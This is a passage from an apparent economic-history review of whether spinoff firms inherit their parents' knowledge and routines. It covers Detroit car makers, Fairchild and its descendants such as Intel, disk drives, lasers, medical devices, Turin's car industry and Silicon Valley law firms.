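Klepper argues that if being in Detroit helped firms, it should have helped all of them. It had no visible benefit for inexperienced firms, none of which lasted more than ten years there, although some did elsewhere. He also found that the parent's record had about the same effect on a spinoff inside and outside the Detroit area. This is a good argument against benefits that reach every local firm. It is a weaker argument against benefits that pass between people who know each other, because an inexperienced founder may have had nobody to ask.

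In *The Determinants of Geographic Concentration of Industry*, Cabral, Wang and Xu (2011) treated firms linked by spinoffs as a family and asked whether a firm was less likely to close in years when it had more relatives. They separated relatives in the same production centre from those farther away. They reasoned that distance should matter if relatives help each other, but not if a firm's strength is inherited.

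Each additional leading producer among a firm's local relatives cut its odds of closing by about 38%. Each additional one among relatives farther away cut them by about 8%, an estimate indistinguishable from zero. Cabral and colleagues conclude that the family advantage probably comes from a local network, not heredity. The gap between the two estimates is large enough to take seriously, but when they count all relatives instead of only leading producers, the estimates are much closer and could easily be the same.

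Distance may not separate the two explanations cleanly, because the spinoffs that moved away may have had less to inherit. Klepper notes that some founders who settled far from their parent companies had left their jobs and moved on before they started a firm. Two of the eleven firms that left the Detroit area had founders who had been sales agents in other cities, and a sales agent would know little about how the factory worked. A founder who moves across the country is also less likely to bring colleagues who know the other parts of a routine.

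A network could also let a spinoff keep inheriting routines after its founder leaves the parent. A founder who stays in town can ask a former colleague how the old firm solved a problem, and can hire the people who solved it. This would look like a local benefit in the figures, even though the practice came from the parent. So the finding counts against the idea that founders take everything with them on the day they leave, but less against the idea that spinoffs learn from their parents.

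Cabral, Wang and Xu (2018), in *Competitors, Complementors, Parents and Places*, keep this interpretation but give spinoffs a larger role in the rise of Detroit than their earlier draft, which treated them as secondary. They fit a model of the industry to the years before most firms failed, then remove one feature at a time and measure how much worse the model explains where firms were. By this measure, spinoffs account for about 60% of the clustering if the locations of carriage makers are taken as fixed, and about 80% if the model explains those locations as well. The features' contributions add up to more than 100% because local competition pushes firms apart.

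Nearly all of the spinoff contribution comes from the unusually high rate at which Detroit firms produced spinoffs. Klepper had found the same thing. Until 1916, a Detroit firm was about three times as likely to have a spinoff in a given year as a firm with a similar record elsewhere. Cabral and colleagues point to a 1905 Michigan law that banned non-compete agreements. The law may well have made it easier to leave, but it can't be the whole explanation, because the difference almost vanished after 1916 while the ban stayed in force.

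This bears on why Detroit had so many car makers, not on whether they resembled their parent companies. A law that lets more people leave their employers would produce a cluster even if every founder ran his firm in a new way.

### Was Detroit ahead before the spinoffs?

In *Scaling Production*, Pillai returns to the histories of individual firms and disputes Klepper's account of Detroit more directly. He argues that some of the key firms Klepper counts as spinoffs may not be spinoffs. He also objects that the analysis relies mainly on survival and leaves out how many cars each firm made. Finally, he argues that it covers so long a period that later successes may influence the explanation of how Detroit got ahead.

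The first objection could matter a good deal for the survival estimates. For instance, the effect of having the largest producer as a parent is based on so few spinoffs that reclassifying two or three might change it noticeably. The broader finding that spinoffs outlasted inexperienced firms is less sensitive to such changes because it compares 145 firms with 352.

Klepper judges a spinoff's performance mainly by how long it lasted, and it is fair to object that this ignores output. A workshop that sold a few dozen cars a year for twenty years counts as more successful by this measure than a firm that grew quickly and closed after eight. Klepper does use lists of the leading makes, but to show Detroit's dominance and to identify strong parent firms.

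Pillai puts Detroit in the lead by 1903 and calls it the undisputed hub by 1910. Figures from Cabral and colleagues also support an early date, with Detroit having a quarter of the country's car makers and more than half of the output in 1905. Only 16 spinoffs had entered anywhere in the United States by the end of 1904, so spinoffs can't have done much to create Detroit's lead, though they may have extended it. Klepper's explanation also begins with the four early firms, so the disagreement is mainly about how much the later spinoffs added.

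Pillai attributes Detroit's rise to firms that learned to manufacture cars by putting them on the market and finding out how technology, customers' expectations and the car's abilities affected one another. Their employees would have gained useful knowledge to take to firms of their own.

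## What did the firms spun out of Fairchild carry over, and what did they leave behind?

The history of Silicon Valley's chip makers covers a wider range of practices than the record on car engines, including how founders managed people, paid them and organized research. The evidence is also more uneven, because Klepper counted firms, products and sales, but much of what we know about how these companies worked comes from people who ran them.

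### From Shockley's laboratory to Intel

William Shockley, one of the three inventors of the transistor at Bell Labs, started Shockley Semiconductor Laboratory south of San Francisco in 1955. Eight of the scientists and engineers he recruited resigned after about a year and a half. In September 1957 they founded Fairchild Semiconductor with money from Fairchild Camera and Instrument, a military contractor on Long Island. Shockley's company never succeeded commercially, while Fairchild did well almost immediately and had 13% of the American semiconductor market by 1966.

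Fairchild's first general manager left in 1959 to found a competitor, Rheem Semiconductor, and other employees founded Signetics and Amelco two years later. Of the 23 spinoffs started in Silicon Valley between 1967 and 1969, eight came from Fairchild, including National Semiconductor, Intel and Advanced Micro Devices (AMD).

Klepper counted more than 100 semiconductor firms that entered in Silicon Valley between 1957 and 1986. Almost all were spinoffs, and almost all descended from Fairchild in one way or another. He traced 91 spinoffs of American producers. The table gives figures for five of the parents, based on an annual list of larger producers that a consulting company began in 1974.

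| Parent | Spinoffs | Spinoffs on the list of larger producers | Spinoffs ever among the 20 largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairchild | 24 | 14 | 7 |
| National | 9 | 4 | 1 |
| Intel | 6 | 6 | 2 |
| Signetics | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| Texas Instruments | 3 | 3 | 2 |

The records miss many small spinoffs outside Silicon Valley, but even counting only larger firms, Fairchild had 14 spinoffs and Texas Instruments had three. Texas Instruments sold more semiconductors than Fairchild and was as important in developing the silicon transistor and the integrated circuit, so technical strength alone doesn't explain why so many people left Fairchild. Klepper points to turmoil at Fairchild under outside owners who knew little about the industry. He also suggests California's refusal to enforce non-compete clauses as a possible cause.

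Some firms described as descended from Fairchild are only loosely connected to it. Jean Hoerni, one of Fairchild's eight founders, later founded Intersil, but Klepper codes Intersil as a spinoff of Union Carbide because Hoerni worked there in between. Other firms count as connected because a founder once worked at Fairchild.

By 1980 Signetics, National, Intel and AMD together had 32% of the market, while Fairchild, whose share had never exceeded 13%, had 7%. Klepper concludes that spinoffs must have done some things differently from their parents, but admits that his theory of inherited traits doesn't explain what.

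### Did better parents have better spinoffs?

Klepper estimates that spinoffs of the 20 largest producers had an exit hazard 84% lower than that of other makers of integrated circuits. But these spinoffs were all on the list of larger producers, while the comparison group includes hundreds of small firms. Larger firms tend to last longer whoever founded them, and he acknowledges that the estimate may exaggerate the effect.

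The Silicon Valley genealogy gives a fairer comparison because it includes small firms and failures. By Klepper's counts, 61 spinoffs in it had a parent that was at some point among the 20 largest producers, and 14 of them (23%) reached the top 20 themselves. Of the 18 spinoffs whose parents never ranked that high, two (11%) reached the top 20, and both had a founder who had worked for a top-20 producer earlier in his career. Spinoffs from top-20 parents did better, as expected, but with so few firms the difference could easily be chance.

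Fairchild itself is a bigger exception to Klepper's model, in which a spinoff can be highly competent only if its parent is. Fairchild was the most influential spinoff in the industry, but its parent, Shockley's laboratory, failed. It isn't among the 91 spinoffs because Klepper didn't count those of Shockley's laboratory.

### What the eight founders learned from Shockley

Only one of Fairchild's eight founders, Robert Noyce, had worked with semiconductors before joining Shockley, and he had worked with germanium instead of silicon. Another founder, Gordon Moore, writes in *The Role of Fairchild in Silicon Technology* (1998) that the group had set out at Shockley's to make a silicon transistor by diffusion, which means heating silicon in a furnace so that small amounts of other elements soak into it and change how it conducts. Shockley then became more interested in the four-layer diode,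 a device he had invented at Bell Labs. At Fairchild, the founders went back to the transistor, continuing a project that their parent firm had put aside.

Fairchild's founders also knew some of what would go wrong. Nobody sold a furnace with the high, even temperature they needed, so they designed and built their own. At both Shockley's company and Fairchild, they made faulty junctions (the boundaries between differently treated regions of silicon) that leaked current they should have blocked. Noyce suggested plating the back of the silicon wafer with nickel, and to Moore's surprise this fixed the fault. Moore then remembered that his best junctions at Shockley's had come from wafers that looked ruined after an out-of-control gallium source spattered them with molten droplets. He realized that molten metal was drawing impurities out of the silicon.

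A competitor would struggle to get this kind of knowledge from documents, since nobody would have written up the spoiled wafers as a success. But Moore's memory of them only helped him understand the cure after Noyce had suggested it. Much of the underlying science was also available to other companies. The American government had required AT&T, which owned Bell Labs, to license its transistor patents, and Bell Labs shared its diffusion research with interested licensees. The founders' advantage over other licensees was probably what they had learned from 18 months of making mistakes.

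Moore was writing some forty years after these events. His technical claims are easier to check than most recollections, because there are patents and published papers from the time, and Hoerni sketched one of the most important ideas in his notebook. His account of the break with Shockley is harder to check and much vaguer, since he mentions only internal problems that the group could not resolve.

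### Managing differently from Shockley

Shockley was an authoritarian manager, and many of his staff disliked him. The eight left after his backers refused a demand to replace him, and he called their departure a betrayal. Fairchild later became known for nearly the opposite style of management. The historian Leslie Berlin studied Noyce's years there, including six as general manager, and argues that his hands-off management helped create a culture that welcomed new ideas in research, manufacturing and marketing.

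Noyce's management style may have come from his temperament as much as from anything he had disliked at Shockley's. None of the founders had much management experience, so their first decision was to advertise for a general manager, and they hired one from Hughes Aircraft, a leading maker of silicon diodes. Noyce took over only when that manager left.

In *The Nature, Sources, and Consequences of Firm Differences*, Holbrook, Cohen and colleagues (2000) present case studies of four early semiconductor producers: Sprague Electric, Motorola, Shockley's laboratory and Fairchild. The firms performed very differently, mainly because they differed in their technological goals and in how well they connected research with manufacturing. Holbrook and colleagues link these differences to the firms' origins and to conditions when they entered the industry, and argue that the effects lasted because the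 firms found it hard to change.

The most useful comparison is between Shockley's company and Fairchild, which began about a mile away with eight of Shockley's people, pursuing one of his original projects. Shockley's company is therefore unlikely to have failed for lack of technical knowledge, and differences in goals and management are a more plausible explanation. But four case studies can't separate the effect of the founders' backgrounds from the companies' other differences.

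There is less evidence that Fairchild's own spinoffs inherited its informality. Some historians give Silicon Valley's loose hierarchies much of the credit for its success. Moore and Davis (2004) say little about such a culture in *Learning the Silicon Valley Way*, as Klepper notes, although Moore was well placed to describe it. They put more weight on founders learning how to run a scientific business, including how to manage incentives inside the company. This learning includes finding out what doesn't work, so a founder may adopt a practice because of his old employer's mistakes.

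### Circuits, colleagues and stock options

The best quantitative evidence of inherited know-how comes from the type of integrated circuit a firm made when it entered the market. A monolithic circuit has all its components in a single piece of silicon, while a hybrid circuit combines pieces of this kind with conventional components. Monolithic circuits eventually took over most of the market. They relied on Fairchild's planar process, which grew out of Hoerni's idea of leaving a layer of oxide on the silicon to protect the junctions.

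In Silicon Valley, 92% of entrants made monolithic circuits from the start, compared with 47% elsewhere. After Klepper adjusted for when each firm entered and what it had made before, the odds that a Silicon Valley firm started with monolithic circuits were about 13 times those of a firm outside the main electronics centres. Firms in New York and Boston did not clearly differ from firms outside the centres, which suggests that being near other electronics companies was not enough. Only 13% of the firms that started without monolithic circuits ever made one later, though some may have had no reason to if their customers were happy with hybrids.

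These figures fit inheritance from Fairchild but can't establish it. Nearly all the spinoffs Klepper could trace made monolithic circuits, and so did their parents. Almost no spinoffs had parents that didn't make them, so he couldn't make the comparison his own definition of inheritance requires. In 2009, Klepper, Kowalski and Veloso used narrower product categories and found that spinoffs were significantly more likely to make a particular type of circuit if their parents made it. This is good evidence that founders carried over product knowledge, but it doesn't show whether they ran their factories the way their parent firms did.

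Founders could also carry over know-how by hiring the people who had it. According to the Computer History Museum's *Fairchild Semiconductor* (2017), Andrew Grove helped lead research at Fairchild on making metal–oxide–semiconductor (MOS) transistors reliable, and Federico Faggin worked there on the first commercial chips with silicon gates. Grove joined Moore and Noyce when they started Intel, and Faggin followed in 1970.

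In *Spinoffs and the Mobility of U.S. Merchant Semiconductor Inventors*, Cheyre, Klepper and Veloso (2015) used patents to track how often inventors changed employers. A patent names the inventor and usually the company that owns it, so an inventor whose successive patents belong to different companies has probably changed jobs. They found that inventors moved more often in Silicon Valley than elsewhere, largely because spinoffs entered there. Spinoffs seem to have had this effect even before the industry was concentrated there. Most of the additional moves were from established firms to recent entrants.

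We would expect this if founders recruited people who knew the other parts of a routine. However, an inventor who joined a new firm may not have come from its parent. Patents also contain little information about technicians and plant managers, who may have known more about how the factory ran.

Stock options, which let employees buy shares later at a price fixed in advance, are harder to count as something Fairchild passed on. Klepper draws on Christophe Lécuyer's history *Making Silicon Valley* and the memoir of Charles Sporck, the manufacturing head who left Fairchild for National. According to these accounts, Fairchild gave its leading managers few options, which was an important reason for the move to National, where the new managers got a stake in the company. That looks more like the selective reversal that disagreement theory predicts than like inheritance. Firms founded later may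 have offered options simply because they were competing for the same engineers.

### Why Intel had no separate research laboratory

Intel's founders deliberately dropped Fairchild's practice of separating research from manufacturing. Moore had seen the problem with it while directing research and development at Fairchild from 1959 to 1968. His staff there did some of the leading work on MOS transistors, in which a voltage on an electrode controls the current beneath a thin layer of oxide. These transistors were slower than the established bipolar ones, but manufacturers could eventually fit many more of them on a chip. Despite this research, Fairchild never became a major seller of MOS products.

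Moore's technical account helps explain why such a result is hard to hand over. The laboratory's first MOS transistors were unstable. His staff had deposited aluminium on them by heating it on a tungsten filament, as they did for other transistors. When they heated the metal with an electron beam instead, the transistors became much more stable, and the staff eventually traced the problem to sodium and similar impurities from the filament. MOS devices needed care at points where bipolar circuits were robust, so a factory could follow a routine that worked well for bipolar circuits and produce MOS transistors that didn't work. Its staff had to know which habits to change, and the people who knew worked in the laboratory.

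Klepper, citing the historian Ross Bassett, reports that Moore's frustration with the split between research and manufacturing was one reason for founding Intel. When Moore and Noyce started the company in 1968, they did not set up a separate research laboratory. Their engineers developed new processes in the production plant, so nobody had to hand the work over to a different organization, but experiments could interfere with production.

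Intel kept much of Fairchild's technology and several of its people but changed the arrangement that Moore blamed for holding them back. In one sense this was a return to early practice, since Fairchild's founders had started with research, development and production in a single building. Whether Intel departed from Fairchild or copied it therefore depends partly on whether we compare it with Fairchild in 1968 or in 1958.

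Berlin's account gives some support to Moore's complaint. She finds that communication between Fairchild's divisions broke down as it grew into a mass producer, and she considers Noyce's leadership inadequate for a company of that kind. But in 1998 Moore himself attributed Fairchild's weakness in MOS mainly to its great success with bipolar circuits. The company was expanding quickly to keep its lead in that market. He added that several important MOS researchers had left to form other companies.

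Both explanations may be true, because a factory struggling to meet demand for one product has little time for another. But they have different implications for Intel. If the bipolar business was the main obstacle, Intel would have escaped it just by being new, with or without a separate laboratory. Moore also had a personal stake in the question, because he had directed the laboratory. Blaming the company's structure reflects better on him than blaming his choice of projects or his dealings with the factory.

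### Whose memories survive

Much of what people say about Fairchild's legacy comes from a few very successful founders. The speakers on the Computer History Museum's *Fairchild Oral History Panel* (2007) were Moore of Intel, Jerry Sanders of AMD and Wilfred Corrigan of LSI Logic. All three companies became leading producers, but 17 of Fairchild's 24 direct spinoffs never reached the top 20, and ten never even appeared on the list of larger producers. Klepper's account of why founders left also covers only Silicon Valley spinoffs that reached the top 20.

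This makes it hard to tell which practices mattered. Most small firms have no separate research laboratory because they can't afford one, so some of the ten obscure spinoffs probably began much as Intel did. If they did, starting without a laboratory can't explain Intel's success. Intel may have been unusual in keeping development in the plant after it could afford a separate laboratory. Similarly, if some spinoffs copied Fairchild's separate laboratory and soon closed, a study of the survivors would make founders look better at leaving bad practices behind than they were.

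Directories, sales records and the genealogy show firms' founding dates, founders, products and market shares, and patents show inventors' moves. Claims about why people left, how Fairchild's managers behaved and what Intel's arrangement was for rely much more on people's memories. Historians' accounts partly depend on those memories too, because historians interview the same people. Lécuyer, for example, was an interviewer for the Science History Institute's *Oral history interview with Gordon E. Moore and Jay T. Last*.

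Some of the recollections are also second-hand. Klepper writes that AMD's founders left after an executive from Motorola took over Fairchild's parent company and brought in new managers. His source is the memoir by Sporck, who had already left for National, a competitor of both Fairchild and AMD.

Participants' accounts can also differ in emphasis. Moore and Davis play down the role of military spending in the rise of Silicon Valley. Yet in his 1998 recollections, Moore says that the first customers for Fairchild's integrated circuits were mostly military contractors, and that the company wanted reliable transistors for the Minuteman missile. Both can be true, because the military could have been an early customer without being the main cause of the region's growth. But a founder explaining his success is likely to give more space to what he learned than to who was buying. The same caution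 applies to Moore's explanation for Intel's lack of a laboratory. A plan or letter from 1968 that gave the reason would be better evidence than what he said decades later.

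## Does the pattern hold in other industries?

Researchers have traced spinoffs in many industries besides cars and chips. Klepper and Thompson reviewed those studies in 2005 and found that spinoffs were about a fifth of entrants and did distinctly well, and that better firms had better spinoffs, so the pattern in Detroit was probably not a fluke. But these findings are limited evidence of what the founders took with them. The most useful studies of other industries measure something missing from the records of cars and chips, such as how advanced the parent's products were when the founder left.

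### Disk drives

*Knowledge Transfer Through Inheritance* (Agarwal, Echambadi and colleagues, 2004) traced the 153 firms that started making computer disk drives between 1977 and 1997. Forty were spinoffs, meaning that at least one founder had worked for an existing drive maker in the year before. The average spinoff had two or three such founders, all of whom had held senior jobs.

Agarwal and colleagues scored every firm on two kinds of know-how, technical and market. For the technical score, they took the best drive a firm made in each diameter, divided its data density by the highest density on the market for that diameter, and averaged the results. A firm whose 8-inch drive held 90% as much per square inch as the best one, and whose 5.25-inch drive held 50% as much, would score 0.7. The market score measured how quickly a firm brought out drives in new diameters. Five smaller diameters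 appeared during these years, and each opened a new market. A firm that sold drives in two of three new diameters within a year of their appearance would score 0.67.

They then compared each spinoff's scores over its whole life with its parent's scores in the year before the spinoff entered. This measure leaves out what the parent did after the founders left, unlike Klepper's count of the years a parent made cars.

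Better parents had better spinoffs on both measures. Each extra point on the parent's technical score is associated with 0.15 more on the spinoff's technical score, and the figure for market scores is 0.11. Both estimates are statistically significant but modest. If one parent was at the frontier in every size it made and another was halfway there, the predicted gap between their spinoffs' technical scores is only 0.075, compared with an industry average score of 0.44.

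We can't tell from these figures which kind of know-how passes on more easily, because the two scales measure different things. Agarwal and colleagues also did not report whether technically strong parents had spinoffs that were quick to market, or whether parents that were quick to market had technically strong spinoffs. If technically strong parents had spinoffs that were better at everything, the likely reason would be that strong firms employ able people. If spinoffs resembled their parents in only one kind of know-how, that would point more specifically to something the founders had learned.

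A simpler comparison seems to show a stronger pattern. Among spinoffs whose parents had pioneered new sizes, 33% were pioneers themselves, compared with 6.8% of the others. But no whole number of firms out of 40 or fewer rounds to 6.8%, so the percentages may be based on years of operation instead of firms. In that case, a few long-lived spinoffs could account for much of the gap.

The market score also depends on when and why a firm started. A firm founded to sell a new size scores 1 as soon as it does so, while a firm that enters between two new sizes scores 0 until the next one appears. Several spinoffs were founded to sell a new size. The founders of Conner Peripherals came from Seagate and Miniscribe, which had developed a 3.5-inch drive and decided not to market it. Conner kept the engineering but chose to sell the drive, much as disagreement theory would predict. Agarwal and colleagues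 write that spinoffs introduced all but one of the new sizes, though Klepper and Thompson, citing the same study, say spinoffs introduced all five.

The evidence that established firms generally held back is less clear. Clayton Christensen interviewed more than 60 executives and concluded that leading firms had built prototypes of smaller drives but dropped them when their customers showed little interest. King and Tucci, however, found that more experienced firms were more likely to enter each new market at any given time, so Conner's founders may have left unusually cautious employers.

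Few founders can have been making inferior copies, because only four of the 40 spinoffs started with a lower technical score than their parents. Part of the spinoffs' advantage probably comes from the way the score works. A new firm may have only one size of drive to keep near the frontier, while its parent's average includes every size it still makes.

### Did inherited know-how keep spinoffs alive?

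Spinoffs in disk drives outlasted every other kind of entrant, but their parents' technology seems to explain little of this. In the units of Agarwal and colleagues' survival model, being a spinoff adds 0.70 to a firm's survival estimate, even after allowing for the firm's own know-how. A full point of technical know-how adds 0.84. Moving a parent from the bottom of the technical scale to the top would raise its spinoff's technical score by only 0.15, which adds about 0.13 to the spinoff's survival estimate. Skill in bringing out new drive sizes had no detectable effect on survival.

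Some entrants were subsidiaries or joint ventures of established drive makers. They had about the same technical lead over unconnected new firms as spinoffs did, but they lasted no longer than the unconnected firms. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that spinoffs gained from being free of a parent's control and from having more motivated founders. The comparison is suggestive at best, because the backed firms were few and varied.

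Franco and Filson, who studied the same industry, did not find that the spinoffs of technically better firms lasted longer. This appears to conflict with Agarwal and colleagues' conclusion that a parent's know-how improves its spinoffs' chances of survival. But Agarwal and colleagues' survival model compares spinoffs with other entrants and leaves out the parent's score. Spinoffs could outlast other entrants as a group even if the spinoffs of the best parents don't last longer than other spinoffs.

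Close resemblance to its parent might also harm a spinoff, because the two then compete for the same customers. Fontana and Zirulia built a model to study how a spinoff's survival depends on how far its product differs from the parent's. There is no sign in the disk drive data that competing with the parent did harm. The estimated survival benefit of starting with a drive size that the parent also sold is 0.72 in the survival model's units, about the same as the benefit of being a spinoff, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out no effect.

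Agarwal and colleagues also argue that founders transfer knowledge better than recruits do. Founders see the whole company, have the authority to change how it works and gain from sharing what they know, whereas employees may keep their knowledge to themselves because it makes them hard to replace. This is plausible, but the researchers' data don't record whom any firm hired. They infer the difference from the gap between spinoffs and other entrants, and those other entrants may have recruited many experienced people or hardly any.

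Founders may also need the old firm to stay in business. In *Death Hurts, But It Isn't Fatal*, Hoetker and Agarwal (2007) studied how knowledge spread from innovative disk drive makers after those firms had left the industry. They found that other firms need a working template to replicate a firm's knowledge. Nelson and Winter thought that a company's second plant had this advantage over a rival. Hoetker and Agarwal's finding concerns other firms in general. Spinoffs might suffer less from losing the template because their founders remember it.

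### Lasers

Different types of laser call for different skills, so a spinoff's first product is a reasonable clue to what its founders knew. In *Entry by Spinoffs*, Klepper and Sleeper (2005) use data on all entrants from the start of the laser industry through 1994 and conclude that spinoffs inherit knowledge that shapes what they are like at birth. In their review, Klepper and Thompson count 69 spinoffs among the 465 entrants with known backgrounds, which is about 15%, although they give the figure as 17%. They also report that Klepper and Sleeper sorted lasers into eight main types and that spinoffs typically began with one their parents made. Firms tended to keep making a narrow range, so the initial choice had lasting effects.

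The strength of this evidence depends on how often a new firm would match its parent by chance. If the eight laser types were equally popular and a parent made four of them, half of all new firms would match that parent, wherever their founders had worked. Laser firms that made more types also had more spinoffs, which makes chance matches more likely.

Klepper and Sleeper also examined one spinoff for each of the eight types, using a trade journal and interviews with founders. In five cases the founders left to develop a technology they had worked on at the parent, which had chosen not to develop it. Two other spinoffs were founded after another company bought the parent, one of them to serve customers the parent had abandoned after a move.

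Klepper and Thompson argue that such cases count against learning theories, because the leading spinoffs often did what their parents had refused to do. Part of the contradiction comes from how finely researchers sort products. Uniphase and Spectra-Physics both made helium-neon lasers, so their products match by type, but the lasers differed in size, which the companies had disagreed about.

At Coherent, which became one of the two leading laser firms, a founder's most useful knowledge may have been about customers. In *Founder looks back as Coherent marks 40 years in business*, Watson says the idea for the company came in 1965 because managers at Spectra-Physics were unwilling to develop gas-ion lasers. He ran sales and marketing there, so he knew that customers wanted more power and shorter wavelengths than helium-neon lasers could provide. A comparison of the two firms' products could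 miss this inheritance. Watson is a founder recalling events decades later, but his account shows how a spinoff can use what its founder learned at the parent to make something else.

### Medical devices

In *Spawned with a silver spoon?*, Chatterji (2009) used financial and patent data on medical device start-ups to look at whether founders mainly brought technology with them. Start-ups whose founders came from established firms in the industry performed better than other new entrants. Their advantage seems to have come mainly from non-technical knowledge, which in this industry includes how to get a device approved and how to market it, rather than from technology passed on by the parent.

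This seems to conflict with the disk drive results, where technical know-how was associated with longer survival and skill in bringing out new sizes was not. The difference between the industries may be real, since a drive maker could sell its product without a medical regulator's approval. But the measures also differ. Some of what looks like non-technical knowledge in patent data could be technique that nobody recorded, because a patent contains only what someone wrote down and chose to protect. Gordon Moore's memory of the spoiled wafers at Shockley's laboratory, for example, was technical knowledge that no patent would have contained.

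Knowing how to get a device approved is closer to a routine than knowing how to make a particular laser, because approval requires a company to carry out tests and keep records in a set order. But regulators require every device maker to follow a procedure like this, whoever founded it. An experienced founder may run it better, but that doesn't tell us whether they would have kept it if it were optional.

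### When location changes the pattern

How closely a new firm follows its parent may also depend on where it starts. Klepper and Thompson describe research by Gompers and colleagues on venture-backed start-ups that came out of publicly traded companies. Those from companies in Silicon Valley and Massachusetts were less likely than others to work on technology related to the parent's. Founders in these places can more easily find colleagues, advice and money, so they may depend less on what their old employers knew. However, these start-ups could be in any industry, not just the parent's, so many were not spinoffs in the strict sense.

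In San Diego's biotechnology industry, by contrast, most spinoffs set out to develop technologies that their parents had declined to pursue, according to Mitton's 1990 study, which Klepper and Thompson also review. But parents helped finance 40% of the start-ups. A parent that invests in a new firm may continue to influence it, so any resemblance between the two may not come from the founder's time as an employee.

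In their 2019 study of Italian motorcycle makers, Morrison and Boschma object more broadly that Klepper's account leaves out institutions such as schools. *The birth and development of the Italian automotive industry (1894–2015)* (Enrietti, Geuna and colleagues, 2021) tests a similar idea on 396 car makers. Turin is the Italian city most like Detroit, so Klepper's theory should fit well there. Enrietti and colleagues find that spinoffs had an advantage, but they conclude that the basic theory doesn't explain Turin's success.

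From the late nineteenth century, Turin had higher literacy and better education than other Italian car-making cities, and its technical schools trained many of the people who worked for car makers. It also had skilled coach builders, cheap water power and a growing aircraft industry. Enrietti and colleagues find evidence that schooling and links with aircraft making were important. If they are right, two Turin firms might work in similar ways because their engineers had attended the same schools, even if neither founder had worked for the other firm.

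Their results do support one form of inheritance, since firms founded by former racing drivers were more likely to survive. These drivers were also technicians, who could tell engineers how a car behaved and how to adjust it. Klepper's theory gives most weight to managerial skill, whereas this result suggests that technical skill mattered. But a well-known driver might also have found it easier to attract buyers and investors, and survival figures can't separate the effect of his fame from that of his technical knowledge.

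FIAT, the largest firm in Turin, deliberately copied its best-known practice from Ford, although none of its founders had come from Ford. FIAT's Giovanni Agnelli made several trips to see Ford's factories in the early 1900s. The company later adopted a strategy it called "Make as Ford", and in 1919 it established the Lingotto plant, the first in Europe designed for mass production. A genealogy of founders wouldn't show this connection. However, visitors could see an assembly line, and many other routines can't be observed that way.

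### How few studies observe a practice

Klepper studied industries such as cars, tyres and antibiotics by identifying every firm that entered them. In slides for a workshop, he lists what to record about each firm, including when it entered and left, where it was based, who owned it and where its founders had worked. The list also includes the leading firms' market shares, innovations and patents, and some firms' first products, but not how a firm made decisions or checked its work. Trade directories rarely contain such information, so a researcher would need internal documents or interviews with people at both the spinoff and its parent.

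Product measures are therefore only indirect evidence about routines. The density of a disk drive depends on several technologies, and two firms could reach the same density by different methods. Survival is even less direct evidence, because money and good timing also affect it. Even the study of car engines, which comes closest to observing a practice, covers a single production decision and doesn't show how either firm ran its engine shop.

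The table includes the earlier results for American cars and chips for comparison.

| Industry | What founders may have inherited | How researchers measured it | What they found |
|---|---|---|---|
| American cars | Making engines in-house | Argyres and Mostafa used published specifications for 64 entrants | Spinoffs were more likely to make engines if their parents did, but there was no such pattern for five other parts |
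| Integrated circuits | Knowledge of a type of circuit | Klepper, Kowalski and Veloso compared product categories | Spinoffs were more likely to make a type of circuit if their parents made it |
| Disk drives | Technical know-how | Agarwal and colleagues compared data density with the best drive of the same size | A parent's score modestly predicted its spinoff's score |
| Disk drives | Skill in bringing out new sizes | Agarwal and colleagues counted the new sizes a firm sold within a year of their first appearance | A parent's score predicted its spinoff's score, but the skill had no detectable effect on survival |
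| Lasers | Knowledge of a type of laser | Klepper and Sleeper compared first products across eight types | Spinoffs usually began with a type their parents made |
| Medical devices | Technical and non-technical knowledge | Chatterji used patents and financial data | Spinoffs did better than other new firms, mainly because of non-technical knowledge |
| Italian cars | Racing drivers' technical skill | Enrietti and colleagues related founders' backgrounds to survival among 396 firms | Firms founded by drivers were more likely to survive, but spinoffs alone did not explain Turin's success |

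## Are norms and internal controls inherited, or only technical knowledge?

Law firms are a good place to ask whether founders inherit more than technology, because they have no engine or circuit for a founder to copy. Lawyers who leave to start their own firm take clients, legal skill and an idea of how to run an office. Phillips studied law firms twice, first looking at which ones survived and then at which ones made women partners. The second study is probably the closest historical parallel to an inherited oversight norm, because a new firm can neglect promoting women for years without going out of business, just as it can neglect checking a product before release.

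### Founders' rank and the survival of law firms

For his 2002 study, Phillips used an annual directory of Silicon Valley's lawyers and their ranks. From it he identified 513 firms that had at least two lawyers between 1946 and 1996. He counted 137 of them as spinoffs because at least one founder had worked at another firm in the area during the previous three years. Associates are salaried lawyers, partners own the firm, and name partners are the ones it is named after.

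Phillips's model assumes that the exit hazard is constant within each age range, such as a firm's first six years, but can differ between ranges. The table converts his estimates into percentages.

| Comparison | Difference in exit hazard |
|---|---|
| Spinoff in its first six years, compared with a firm that had no local parent | 38% lower |
| Spinoff founded by a name partner, compared with one founded by an associate | 56% lower |
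| Spinoff founded by a regular partner, compared with one founded by an associate | 46% lower |
| Spinoff whose parent had recently closed, compared with other spinoffs | 134% higher |

The estimate for regular partners is only marginally significant, and spinoffs had no clear advantage after their first six years.

Name partners deal with the most important clients, so their spinoffs could have lasted longer without inheriting any routines. However, each doubling of the parent's size is associated with a hazard of failure about 34% lower for spinoffs founded by associates and regular partners, but about 18% higher for those founded by name partners. If clients were all that mattered, name partners should have gained the most from a large parent. Phillips suggests that these partners brought routines suited to a large, bureaucratic firm to a small one. He concludes that founders may transfer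 routines whether or not they are useful.

If Phillips is right, founders might also carry over a costly safeguard out of habit. But a senior partner who was used to a large support staff may just have struggled without it. Phillips takes the result for spinoffs of firms that had closed as a sign that bad routines pass to the next firm, but founders leaving a failing firm may also have had fewer clients to bring.

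When people left to found a rival, the parent firm's hazard of closing rose about fourfold at first and was still about double after seven years. Losing name partners did the most damage. Small firms that lost an associate in this way became less likely to close, perhaps because the parent and the new firm went on to help each other.

Most of this damage looks like competition for clients. A spinoff that worked in up to a quarter of its parent's areas of law raised the parent's hazard of failure by about half, while one that worked in more than half raised it about sevenfold. Phillips acknowledges that it is less clear whether the loss of routines hurt the parents. He also checked whether lawyers were leaving firms that were about to fail, and found no evidence that such firms had more spinoffs.

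### Women partners at the parent and the spinoff

In *Organizational Genealogies and the Persistence of Gender Inequality*, Phillips (2005) asked whether a parent's treatment of women predicted how women fared at its spinoffs. He followed 134 spinoffs founded after 1962 until each had its first woman partner, closed, or reached the end of the study in 1996. Only 18 had a woman partner during that time.

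For each parent firm, Phillips calculated the share of its years, up to the founder's departure, in which it had at least one woman partner, and he did the same for women associates. A firm that had a woman partner for five of its 20 years would score 0.25, even if she had left before the future founder arrived. This let him separate the firm's history from the founder's own experience of working with women.

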